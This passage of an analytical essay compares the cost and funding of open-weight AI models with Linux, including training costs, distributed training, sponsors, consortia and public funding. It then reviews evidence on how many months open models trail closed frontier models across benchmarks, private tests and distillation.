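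Many other contributors work on the harness, the program that gives the model tools, files and instructions. Addy Osmani, a software engineer quoted by O'Reilly, says almost nobody he works with changes a model's weights, but they constantly rewrite the software around it. People can read, test and merge this code like any other software. In the same article, O'Reilly compares it to the Apache web server, which grew because outsiders could add modules without asking permission. He contrasts Apache with OpenOffice, whose large, tightly connected code never attracted much of a community. But an open harness can often use a closed model as easily as an open one, so better harnesses do not necessarily help open models catch up.

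The optimization researcher Ben Recht wants a broader research community around fully open language models. Kelkar quotes his view that open weights are "a nice first step" and that such a community also needs people, data and computing power. Recht complains that small innovations on small models no longer have an impact. An idea that works on a model a student can afford to train may fail on one a thousand times larger, and testing it at that scale costs money.

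## What frontier models cost and who pays for open ones, 2020 to 2026

Testing an idea on a large model has become very expensive. In 2020 OpenAI could train GPT-3 with a few million dollars' worth of computing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By 2024 the company was spending about $5 billion a year on computing for research and training, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Linux was expensive too, although the cost of AI is a common reason for doubting that open models can repeat its success. The cost of Linux is easy to overlook because thousands of people and companies each covered a small part of it, mostly by contributing working time.

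### What it would cost to rebuild Linux

In October 2004 someone offered the Linux kernel's developers $50,000 for the right to use one version of it under a more permissive licence. Kernel developer Ingo Molnar replied that writing the kernel from scratch would cost about $176 million. Wheeler (2004), in *The Linux Kernel*, thought this estimate was far too low because Molnar's method treated the kernel as an ordinary program.

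Both men used a standard formula, based on past software projects, that predicts how much work a program takes from its length. Wheeler's version for the kernel was

person-months = 1.55 × 3 × *L*^1.12,

where *L* is the length in thousands of lines. Because of the exponent, a program twice as long takes about 2.2 times as much work. The factor of 1.55 allows for the difficulty of writing a kernel, partly offset by the skill of the people doing it. The kernel had about 4.3 million lines, so the formula gives some 54,000 person-months, or 4,500 person-years. At an average programmer's salary plus overheads, that comes to $612 million.

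A distribution costs much more because it includes thousands of other programs. Wheeler's *More Than a Gigabuck* (2001) put Red Hat Linux 7.1 at over $1 billion. In 2008, the Linux Foundation's *Estimating the Total Cost of a Linux Distribution* put Fedora 9, a successor to Red Hat Linux 7.1, at $10.8 billion and the kernel alone at $1.4 billion. Wheeler later gave a figure of about $3 billion for the kernel as of March 2011.

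| What the money would buy or bought | Period | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the Linux kernel | 2004 | $612 million |
| Rebuilding the Linux kernel | 2011 | $3 billion |
| Rebuilding Fedora 9 | 2008 | $10.8 billion |
| OpenAI's final training runs | 2024 | $500 million |
| OpenAI's computing for research and training | 2024 | $5 billion |
| The same at MiniMax, a Chinese start-up | Year to September 2025 | $141 million |
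| The same at Z.ai, another Chinese start-up | Year to June 2025 | $216 million |
| All of Anthropic's computing | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| All of OpenAI's computing | 2026 | $50 billion |

The Linux figures are rough. Molnar's and Wheeler's estimates for the same code differ by a factor of 3.5, and neither includes the competing versions that developers wrote and discarded. The kernel has grown from about 14 million lines in 2011, counting comments and blank lines, to more than 40 million. By Wheeler's formula, that growth would raise the 2011 estimate to $9 billion to $10 billion.

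The AI figures also differ in kind. OpenAI's $50 billion is a commitment reported by Epoch AI, roughly three times what the company spent in 2025. Anthropic's figure comes from the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.3 billion for the same six months a year earlier. Both companies' totals include the cost of answering customers' requests.

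### Paying at once, and then again

A single final training run is not unusually expensive by the standards of open software. All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together cost less than Wheeler's estimate of the cost of developing the 2004 Linux kernel.

AI companies do spend money much faster. The Linux kernel's $612 million, spread over the 13 years to 2004, averages $47 million a year. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion went to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That is at least $4.5 billion in six months, about 190 times the kernel's average rate.

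The formula that Denain and Wu use to price a training run helps explain why an AI developer cannot simply take longer:

cost = *F* / (*P* × *m* × 3,600) × *r*.

Here *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *P* is a chip's peak number of operations per second, *m* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *r* is the hourly price of a chip. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 112 million chip-hours on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and reach a quarter of that speed in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. Finishing it in 100 days requires nearly 47,000 chips working together.

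A developer could use a tenth as many chips for 1,000 days at the same total price. But by then its competitors would have released several better models, and its own would be based on methods almost three years old. A half-finished run leaves a working model, but few people will want it if a better one is available. Linux, by contrast, was useful to some people within months, and each new driver helped the people who needed it as soon as it arrived.

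Linux developers also get to keep most of what they have already paid for. Suppose a project spends *I* dollars a year and its accumulated work loses a share *d* of its value each year. The value of that work eventually levels off at

*K* = *I* / *d*.

If a software project spends $100 million a year and its old code loses 10 percent of its value annually, the code's total value builds up to $1 billion. If an AI developer spends the same amount but each year's new model makes the old one worthless, it never has more than $100 million worth of model. A patient group with a small budget can therefore catch up in software, while in AI it would have to match its competitors' spending in every generation. This example exaggerates the AI developer's losses, because developers keep their data, training software and knowledge when they discard the weights.

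A large training run also needs a single plan, because someone has to settle the model's design, choose its data and pay for the chips before it starts. About 1,000 developers at 100 companies contributed to each new version of the Linux kernel in 2008, according to iTnews' *Linux code worth $10.8bn*, and those companies did not have to agree on a budget with each other. A foundation that lives on donations could not sign computing contracts as large as Anthropic's. A draft of the company's prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that it largely cannot cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The final version put the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, some of them lasting 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

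In 2024, timing and the need for coordination were probably bigger obstacles than the cost of the final model. By 2026, the total cost had become an obstacle too. OpenAI's planned spending on computing for 2026 is more than four times the estimated cost of rebuilding all of Fedora 9.

### Where most of the computing goes

Final training runs use a small part of a laboratory's research computing. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research and development with the estimated cost of training the models it released. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Lambert's round figure of 80 percent for all other research and development is close to MiniMax's share and somewhat low for the other two.

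Developers spend the rest on trying things out. They test ideas on small models and repeat the promising tests on larger ones. They also use models to generate training data and train some models that they never release. Most of this work produces knowledge, including knowledge of what doesn't work, and knowledge is much easier to share than computing power.

Many people confused the two costs for DeepSeek's V3 model, taking the reported cost of training as the price of building a leading model. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. If V3's final run took the same share of the budget as Z.ai's runs did, the whole effort would have cost about $45 million in computing.

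A follower can save money by skipping research that others have already done. Suppose the final run takes a share *f* of a leader's budget, and a follower can skip a share *s* of the research. The follower's cost, as a fraction of the leader's, is

*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*).

If *f* is 20 percent, a follower that skips half the research pays 60 percent of what the leader paid. One that skips all of it still pays 20 percent, because it has to train its own model. Copying findings can therefore reduce the cost by a factor of five at most, or about ten if the final run's share is as small as OpenAI's.

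A company that skips a lot of research should end up spending a larger share of its budget on final runs. If each company would otherwise divide its money as OpenAI does, with 9.6 percent going to final runs, MiniMax's share would fit a company that skipped about 64 percent of the research, and Z.ai's would fit one that skipped only 24 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive on whether catching up is cheaper, since it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded.

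The best examples of laboratories using each other's published findings come from China. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text and so reduces the memory it needs. Moonshot used it the following year in its Kimi K2 model. Moonshot also tested Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a network's weights, and reported in February 2025 that it needed only about half as much computing as the usual one. Z.ai then used Muon to train GLM-4.5. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had to pay to find out whether the method it borrowed worked on large models. Lambert thinks this sharing lets Chinese laboratories keep going for longer than outsiders expect.

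Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that followers probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the computing power by copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. After learning of an advance, followers still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leaders keep working. The essay estimates that distillation helps more than copying methods does, narrowing the gap severalfold without closing it. The evidence is patchy, as the essay notes, and comes partly from a few benchmarks on which distilled models do unusually well.

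The two kinds of saving differ in who paid for the original work. Moonshot and DeepSeek paid for the findings they exchanged. If Chinese laboratories also distil American models, as Anthropic has alleged, then open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) puts it. Artzi notes that others dispute how much distillation took place and how well it works.

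### Training over scattered computers

Open developers could also try to avoid paying for all the computing themselves by using other people's chips, as Leela Chess Zero did. But ordinary training requires the machines to combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes each, each machine would have to send 40 gigabytes per step. That would take 53 minutes on a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, while a data centre completes the whole step in seconds.

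Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around much of this in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. Prime Intellect used the method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips across three continents. Its sites exchanged changes every 100 steps and rounded each number from four bytes to one, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400.

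A larger project, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026. It let anyone with suitable machines join, and trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for every weight and token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

That is eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 used and about one and a half times as much as GPT-3, so training on scattered computers had reached the scale of the 2020 frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly 1,000 times as many as the scattered run.

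Better methods alone are unlikely to close this gap, because the leaders own or rent so many of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Someone still has to pay for the chips when training is spread across many locations. Covenant-72B's participants needed servers with several data-centre chips, and the project rewarded them with cryptocurrency.

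Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered computers because in much of the work, the model attempts problems, and each attempt is independent, like one of Leela's training games. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way in 2025, but it started with a model that Alibaba had already pretrained, so the most expensive shared step had taken place in a company's data centre.

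### Who pays for open-weight models

Closed laboratories increasingly use customer revenue to pay for the next model. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It still depends on investors, who provided most of the $141.1 billion it had raised. OpenAI depends on investors more heavily. Its leaked accounts for 2025 show $34 billion in costs and $13.07 billion in revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

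Open-weight models have no such steady source of money, because anyone can sell access to them. They rely on sponsors, as Linux does, but are much more vulnerable to losing one. Intel employed the most contributors to Linux 7.0 and wrote about a tenth of the changes, so the kernel could survive its departure. A leading open-weight model usually has one sponsor, and nobody else can produce its successor if that sponsor loses interest.

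Meta has already pulled back from open releases. Less than two years after Mark Zuckerberg's letter in praise of open models, it released Muse Spark without the weights. It had reportedly considered dropping its largest planned Llama model in favour of a closed one. In April 2026 Meta said it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. That would be only a partial return, because the open versions would come out later than Meta's own closed models.

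Alibaba has also moved away from open models. It built much of its reputation among developers on the open Qwen models, and it can profit from them by renting out computers to run them. But it did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, whose launch Bloomberg reported in November 2026. Alibaba says the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) found a similar pattern across many developers. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best open one on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have open weights. Large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to release theirs, probably because a better model could improve their many products. The data come from the early years of language models and show a correlation, so other differences between the models may explain part of it. But a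 company clearly gives up little by publishing a model that trails its competitors, and much more once its model beats them. Sponsors may therefore pay for open models to catch up, then stop publishing just as those models take the lead.

The owner of each new AI model can decide whether to release it openly. Linux's sponsors did not face this choice, because the licence kept the kernel's code open and IBM and Intel sold other products.

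The Chinese start-ups have less money to fall back on. MiniMax and Z.ai each raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million and a net loss of about $512 million, although much of the loss came from revaluing its shares. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot will all show signs of financial trouble if they keep publishing their best models. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3, which looks like an early attempt to collect some of the money those companies make.

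The Chinese government could keep such companies going for its own reasons. Artzi thinks the rise of China's open-model laboratories is probably due to industrial policy, but warns that outsiders cannot tell how much state support the laboratories receive. If he is right, their financial accounts may be a poor guide to how long they will last.

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to pay, since free models create demand for its chips. Wired reported in March 2026 that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. That is an average of $5.2 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Nvidia also announced the Nemotron Coalition, named after its own models. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* describes the first project as a base model that Nvidia and the French company Mistral will develop together. Other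 members will contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for the model's later training.

The coalition gives open models a rich sponsor, but Nvidia could also withdraw its support. Its biggest customers include the companies that sell closed models, and they may object if Nemotron becomes a serious competitor. They could also design their own chips and reduce the profits that fund Nemotron. Interconnects adds that if Nvidia's models became good enough, the company might prefer to keep them private.

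Amazon helps show why cloud companies may not fund open frontier models. It rents out computers, so it benefits from good, cheap models, just as it benefits from Linux. But it has also invested in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells access to its closed models. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's own Nova models are also closed. A cloud company that earns money whichever model its customers choose has only a modest reason to pay for an open frontier model.

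### Splitting the bill among companies

Interconnects expects companies that depend on open models to form a consortium eventually. Many firms that could never afford a frontier model might pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost in return for early access or influence over decisions such as the model's size. The essay acknowledges that such groups usually work badly, because training a model requires close attention to one set of goals. It still considers a consortium inevitable, because it expects the companies' need for open models to grow as fewer sponsors are willing to supply them.

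The price of membership depends on what the consortium has to pay for. If the final run costs $2 billion and there are 50 members, each would pay $40 million. But if the final run is only 20 percent of the total cost, the programme would cost $10 billion, or $200 million per member. Relying on published findings for half of the other $8 billion of research would reduce each member's share to $120 million. Members would have to pay again for the next model.

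A company that refused to join would get the same weights on the day of release, so members would each need to gain more than $120 million from early access and influence. Companies can also use Linux without contributing, but contributing costs only a few programmers' salaries, and each company can pay for the features it wants most, as in Joachim Henkel's jukebox model. The members of a consortium that trains one model have to agree on a single set of priorities.

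The members could avoid some of these arguments by sharing only the pretrained model and doing their own post-training. Intel and IBM share LLVM in much this way, and the Nemotron Coalition divides its work similarly. The arrangement is most likely to succeed with a model somewhat behind the frontier, which all the members need and none sells. Companies that want the best model would be paying to help their competitors.

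### Public money

Governments could fund open models without needing a profit, as they did with earlier open software. DARPA funded Berkeley's work on Unix, and several American agencies supported Postgres. Tan and colleagues want governments to do the same for AI, and to pay for running and improving models as well as pretraining them.

Researchers have already trained some important open models on public computers. In 2022 BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, used the French supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. The computing grant was worth roughly €3 million. LAION trained its image-text models on public machines in Germany and Italy. These projects show that a large, loosely organised group can agree on one training run, at least when the computing is free and nobody needs to make money from the result.

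Grants for open models have not kept up with the cost of frontier models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years for fully open models. That is about $30 million a year, a seventh of what Z.ai spent on research computing alone. OpenEuroLLM, a European project with about 20 partner organisations, has a budget of €37.4 million. European governments had earlier spread their computing grants over separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages. Tan and colleagues report that these models served their languages but that none of the projects had enough computing power to reach the frontier.

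Governments can pool much larger sums. The member states of CERN, the physics laboratory, together contribute well over $1 billion a year. An AI programme of that size could spend several times what Z.ai spent on research computing in 2025, though its annual budget would still be less than Anthropic spends in two months. It might do more good by paying for research than by trying to lead with a single model. A public laboratory has no reason to hide its failed experiments, and each one it publishes could save every other open developer the cost of repeating it, although closed laboratories could read the results too.

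## How far open-weight models trail, 2024 to 2026

Open developers have far less computing power than the leading closed developers, but their best models are usually only a few months behind. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and much of the variation comes from which tests the researchers used.

### Counting back from an open model

To measure a lag, researchers take an open model's score and look for the first closed model that scored at least as well. If *C*(*t*) is the best score of any closed model released by date *t*, an open model released on date *T* with a score of *s* has a lag of

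*T* − min{*t* : *C*(*t*) ≥ *s*}.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the index puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

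| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows. The other three are those whose release dates fit his day counts. Ergo was the best American open-weight model when Amazon released it. Amazon keeps its Nova models closed, so its release of Ergo, six months behind the frontier, fits Habibi's finding that companies are more willing to give away models that trail.

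Measuring the lag at release makes open models look their best, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If no other open model had overtaken Kimi K3, the open lag would have risen from 95 days in late July to 195 just before Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced it, averaging 145 days, or nearly five months.

Small differences in score can also change the measured lag a lot, because closed models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model, released on 1 January, scores 100, and a new one released on 1 June scores 110. An open model released on 1 July would be 181 days behind if it scored 100, but only 30 days behind if it scored 101. A single release is therefore weak evidence that the gap is closing.

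### Averages and task lengths

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures were slightly higher than in October 2025, when Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

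These scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, but the true figure could be from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and the top is about level with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. Because other recent models have similar margins, much of the error probably affects them all in the same way and matters less when comparing them.

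Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The research organisation METR gives models tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla calculated that closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as open models' and doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to improve by that factor:

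5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this forecast depends on two growth rates measured over a short period, and a similar forecast had already proved wrong.

### Catching up with each new kind of model

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, which focused first on making models larger, then on training them to reason at length, and then on agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, they averaged scores on tests that were popular at the time, with the best result on each test set to 100. They found that the time open developers took to match an early closed model of the era roughly halved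 from one era to the next.

They also give the average time between closed releases in each era, which makes a second comparison possible:

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Time between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
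| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.7 |

Open developers took fewer months to catch up, but closed laboratories also released models more often, and the lag counted in closed releases did not shrink. This suggests that the halving in months comes partly from the whole industry speeding up. It does not show that open models fell behind, because more frequent releases may each be smaller improvements. The trend is also based on only three eras, and it is much less neat if GPT-5.2 represents the third.

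The measured gap between the same two models depends on the tests used. By Raschka's measure, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. In the SemiAnalysis tests, it was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with the version it released four months later. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o after 71 days by Raschka's measure, but scored 86 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in the SemiAnalysis tests.

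Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a closed laboratory gets a new kind of model to work, and others then learn how and catch up. This resembles what Vinod Valloppillil called "chasing tail-lights". Closed laboratories started all three eras, though open developers followed faster each time.

### The gap that was due to close in December

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously. He repeated the analysis for 18 Artificial Analysis measures and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under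 five months.

Coding accounted for much of the apparent progress. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two months behind, while the lag grew moderately on most of the other measures. An overall index that weights coding heavily can therefore show open models catching up even as they fall further behind in other areas.

Raschka's comparison, also dated 3 December, put the best open model 93 days behind. He used a different index from the same company, so his comparison is not an exact test of the forecast, but the result is hard to reconcile with a lag of zero. The gap on the Intelligence Index itself had narrowed. In April the best open models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and by September Mozilla reported a difference of three points.

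*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, redrew a similar chart with Epoch AI's index and found no such collapse towards zero. Its author suspected that the difference came from the way the two indexes combine tests. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

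1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

The method estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, so hard tasks affect its estimates of strong models more than easy tasks that nearly all of them solve. A plain average of percentages doesn't adjust for difficulty. Changing how much each test counts can change which closed model first reached a given score, whereas rescaling the scores on a single test could not.

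### Tests the developers did not choose

Developers can also train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known public test, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. This is harder to do when the test questions are secret.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that how far it trailed closed models depended heavily on the tests used. The model was about level with closed models released two months earlier on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, but only about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

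Two programming tests show where the difference lies. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which models try to fix problems in real software. In PortBench, an unpublished test CAISI created, models rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test | 97% | 92% | 100% |

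DeepSeek's model was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 16 points behind on the secret one. It was ahead on the mathematics test. The wider gap on the secret test may mean that DeepSeek trained for SWE-bench Verified, or only that it had neglected the skills needed to rewrite whole programs. Either way, public scores made the model look closer to the frontier than it was.

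Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gave a similar result two months later. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench, it scored 41.7, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, so a faulty setup probably does not explain the gap.

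*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also noted that private tests may overstate it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model perform worse than it should.

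Open-weight models usually trail by more on hacking tests than on general indexes, though the lag may be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put two open models 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. The institute had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

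Kimi K3, an open-weight model, entered a public ranking of website-building ability in first place, ahead of every closed model, but it was far behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

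Claude Fable 5 was rated 92 Elo points above Kimi K3 on professional work such as preparing documents and analyses. By the formula used for chess engines, that gap means human or software judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Cloutier and colleagues also preferred Fable 5 for daily work at their company, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

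*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, another LessWrong post, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. That is a personal judgment, but six months is about twice the 95 days that Raschka measured, which fits the comparison of public and private tests.

### Closed models that have not been released

Raschka could compare only models that people outside the companies can use, and closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, and estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days later.

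Open developers also take time to release a finished model. If the lag between two releases is *L*, the closed laboratory waited *d*₁ days after training and the open developer waited *d*₂, then the time between the two finished models is

*L* + *d*₁ − *d*₂.

Amazon Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5. If Anthropic waited 114 days to release its model once it was ready and Amazon waited 30, Ergo was ready 259 days after Fable 5. Amazon's actual delay is unknown, so the 30 days are only an illustration. The correction would be much smaller for a closed model that its developer released as soon as it was ready.

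Longer safety testing at the closed laboratories does not seem to explain why open-weight models caught up faster. Longer testing would delay a closed model's release and give followers more time, but the two delays that Cloutier and colleagues report became shorter. If these delays are typical, they would have made the measured lag grow.

### Why the gap has not widened

Nathan Lambert, who helps develop the open Olmo models at Ai2, estimated in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that open models trailed closed ones by about six months, and he thought the gap was holding steady. He was surprised that open models had stayed so close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power, pay more for data and can learn from many more users, and he wrote that many people would have expected these advantages to produce a growing lead.

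One explanation he suggested is that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, so each further improvement requires several times as much of it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power then stays a fixed distance behind as long as both grow at the same rate. If the leader has *R* times as much effective computing power and multiplies its own by *g* each year, the follower's lag in years is

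log *R* / log *g*.

Suppose the leader's effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better methods, grows tenfold each year. A follower with a tenth as much would be one year behind. If distillation and published research made the follower's computing power four times as effective, the leader's advantage would shrink to 2.5 times and the lag to 0.4 years, or just under five months. The growth rate and the fourfold gain are invented, so the close match with the measured lags proves nothing. The formula does show that the lag should stay steady if the ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's does.

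Epoch AI gave a similar explanation in April 2026, guessing that the gap in ability had changed little because the gap in computing power had too. It had good data only on training runs, where the leaders' advantage had grown somewhat. It warned that the gap in computing power could grow soon, as American companies finish very large data centres and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. It thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who had little commercial reason to admit it, has said that the gap may be widening.

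A market for training tasks also helps the followers. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces or programming projects where a model practises and is scored. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) reports that the leading laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and that followers buy them later at a steep discount. He expects open models to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a popular test. He is less confident about accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more often private.

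### How much open models owe to distillation

Open developers might also stay close by training on the outputs of leading models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

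Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to emphasise how much they copied. Lambert, whose work depends on open models, has reasons to play it down, but he accepts that the amounts were large in two of the three cases. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage, so this much data could clearly improve a model.

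DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert considers its effect negligible. The effect may be larger, because developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with around 4 billion tokens. But a small amount of data helps most when the student model is much weaker than the teacher, and DeepSeek already had a strong model.

R1's students show what distillation transfers well. Epoch AI compared R1 with the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its outputs:

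| Model | MATH, competition problems | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics but lost much more on science questions, which also require broad knowledge. Distillation can therefore make a model look closer to its teacher on some tests than it is overall. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because distillation was only one of several methods Ai2 used, this result gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation reduces the training needed.

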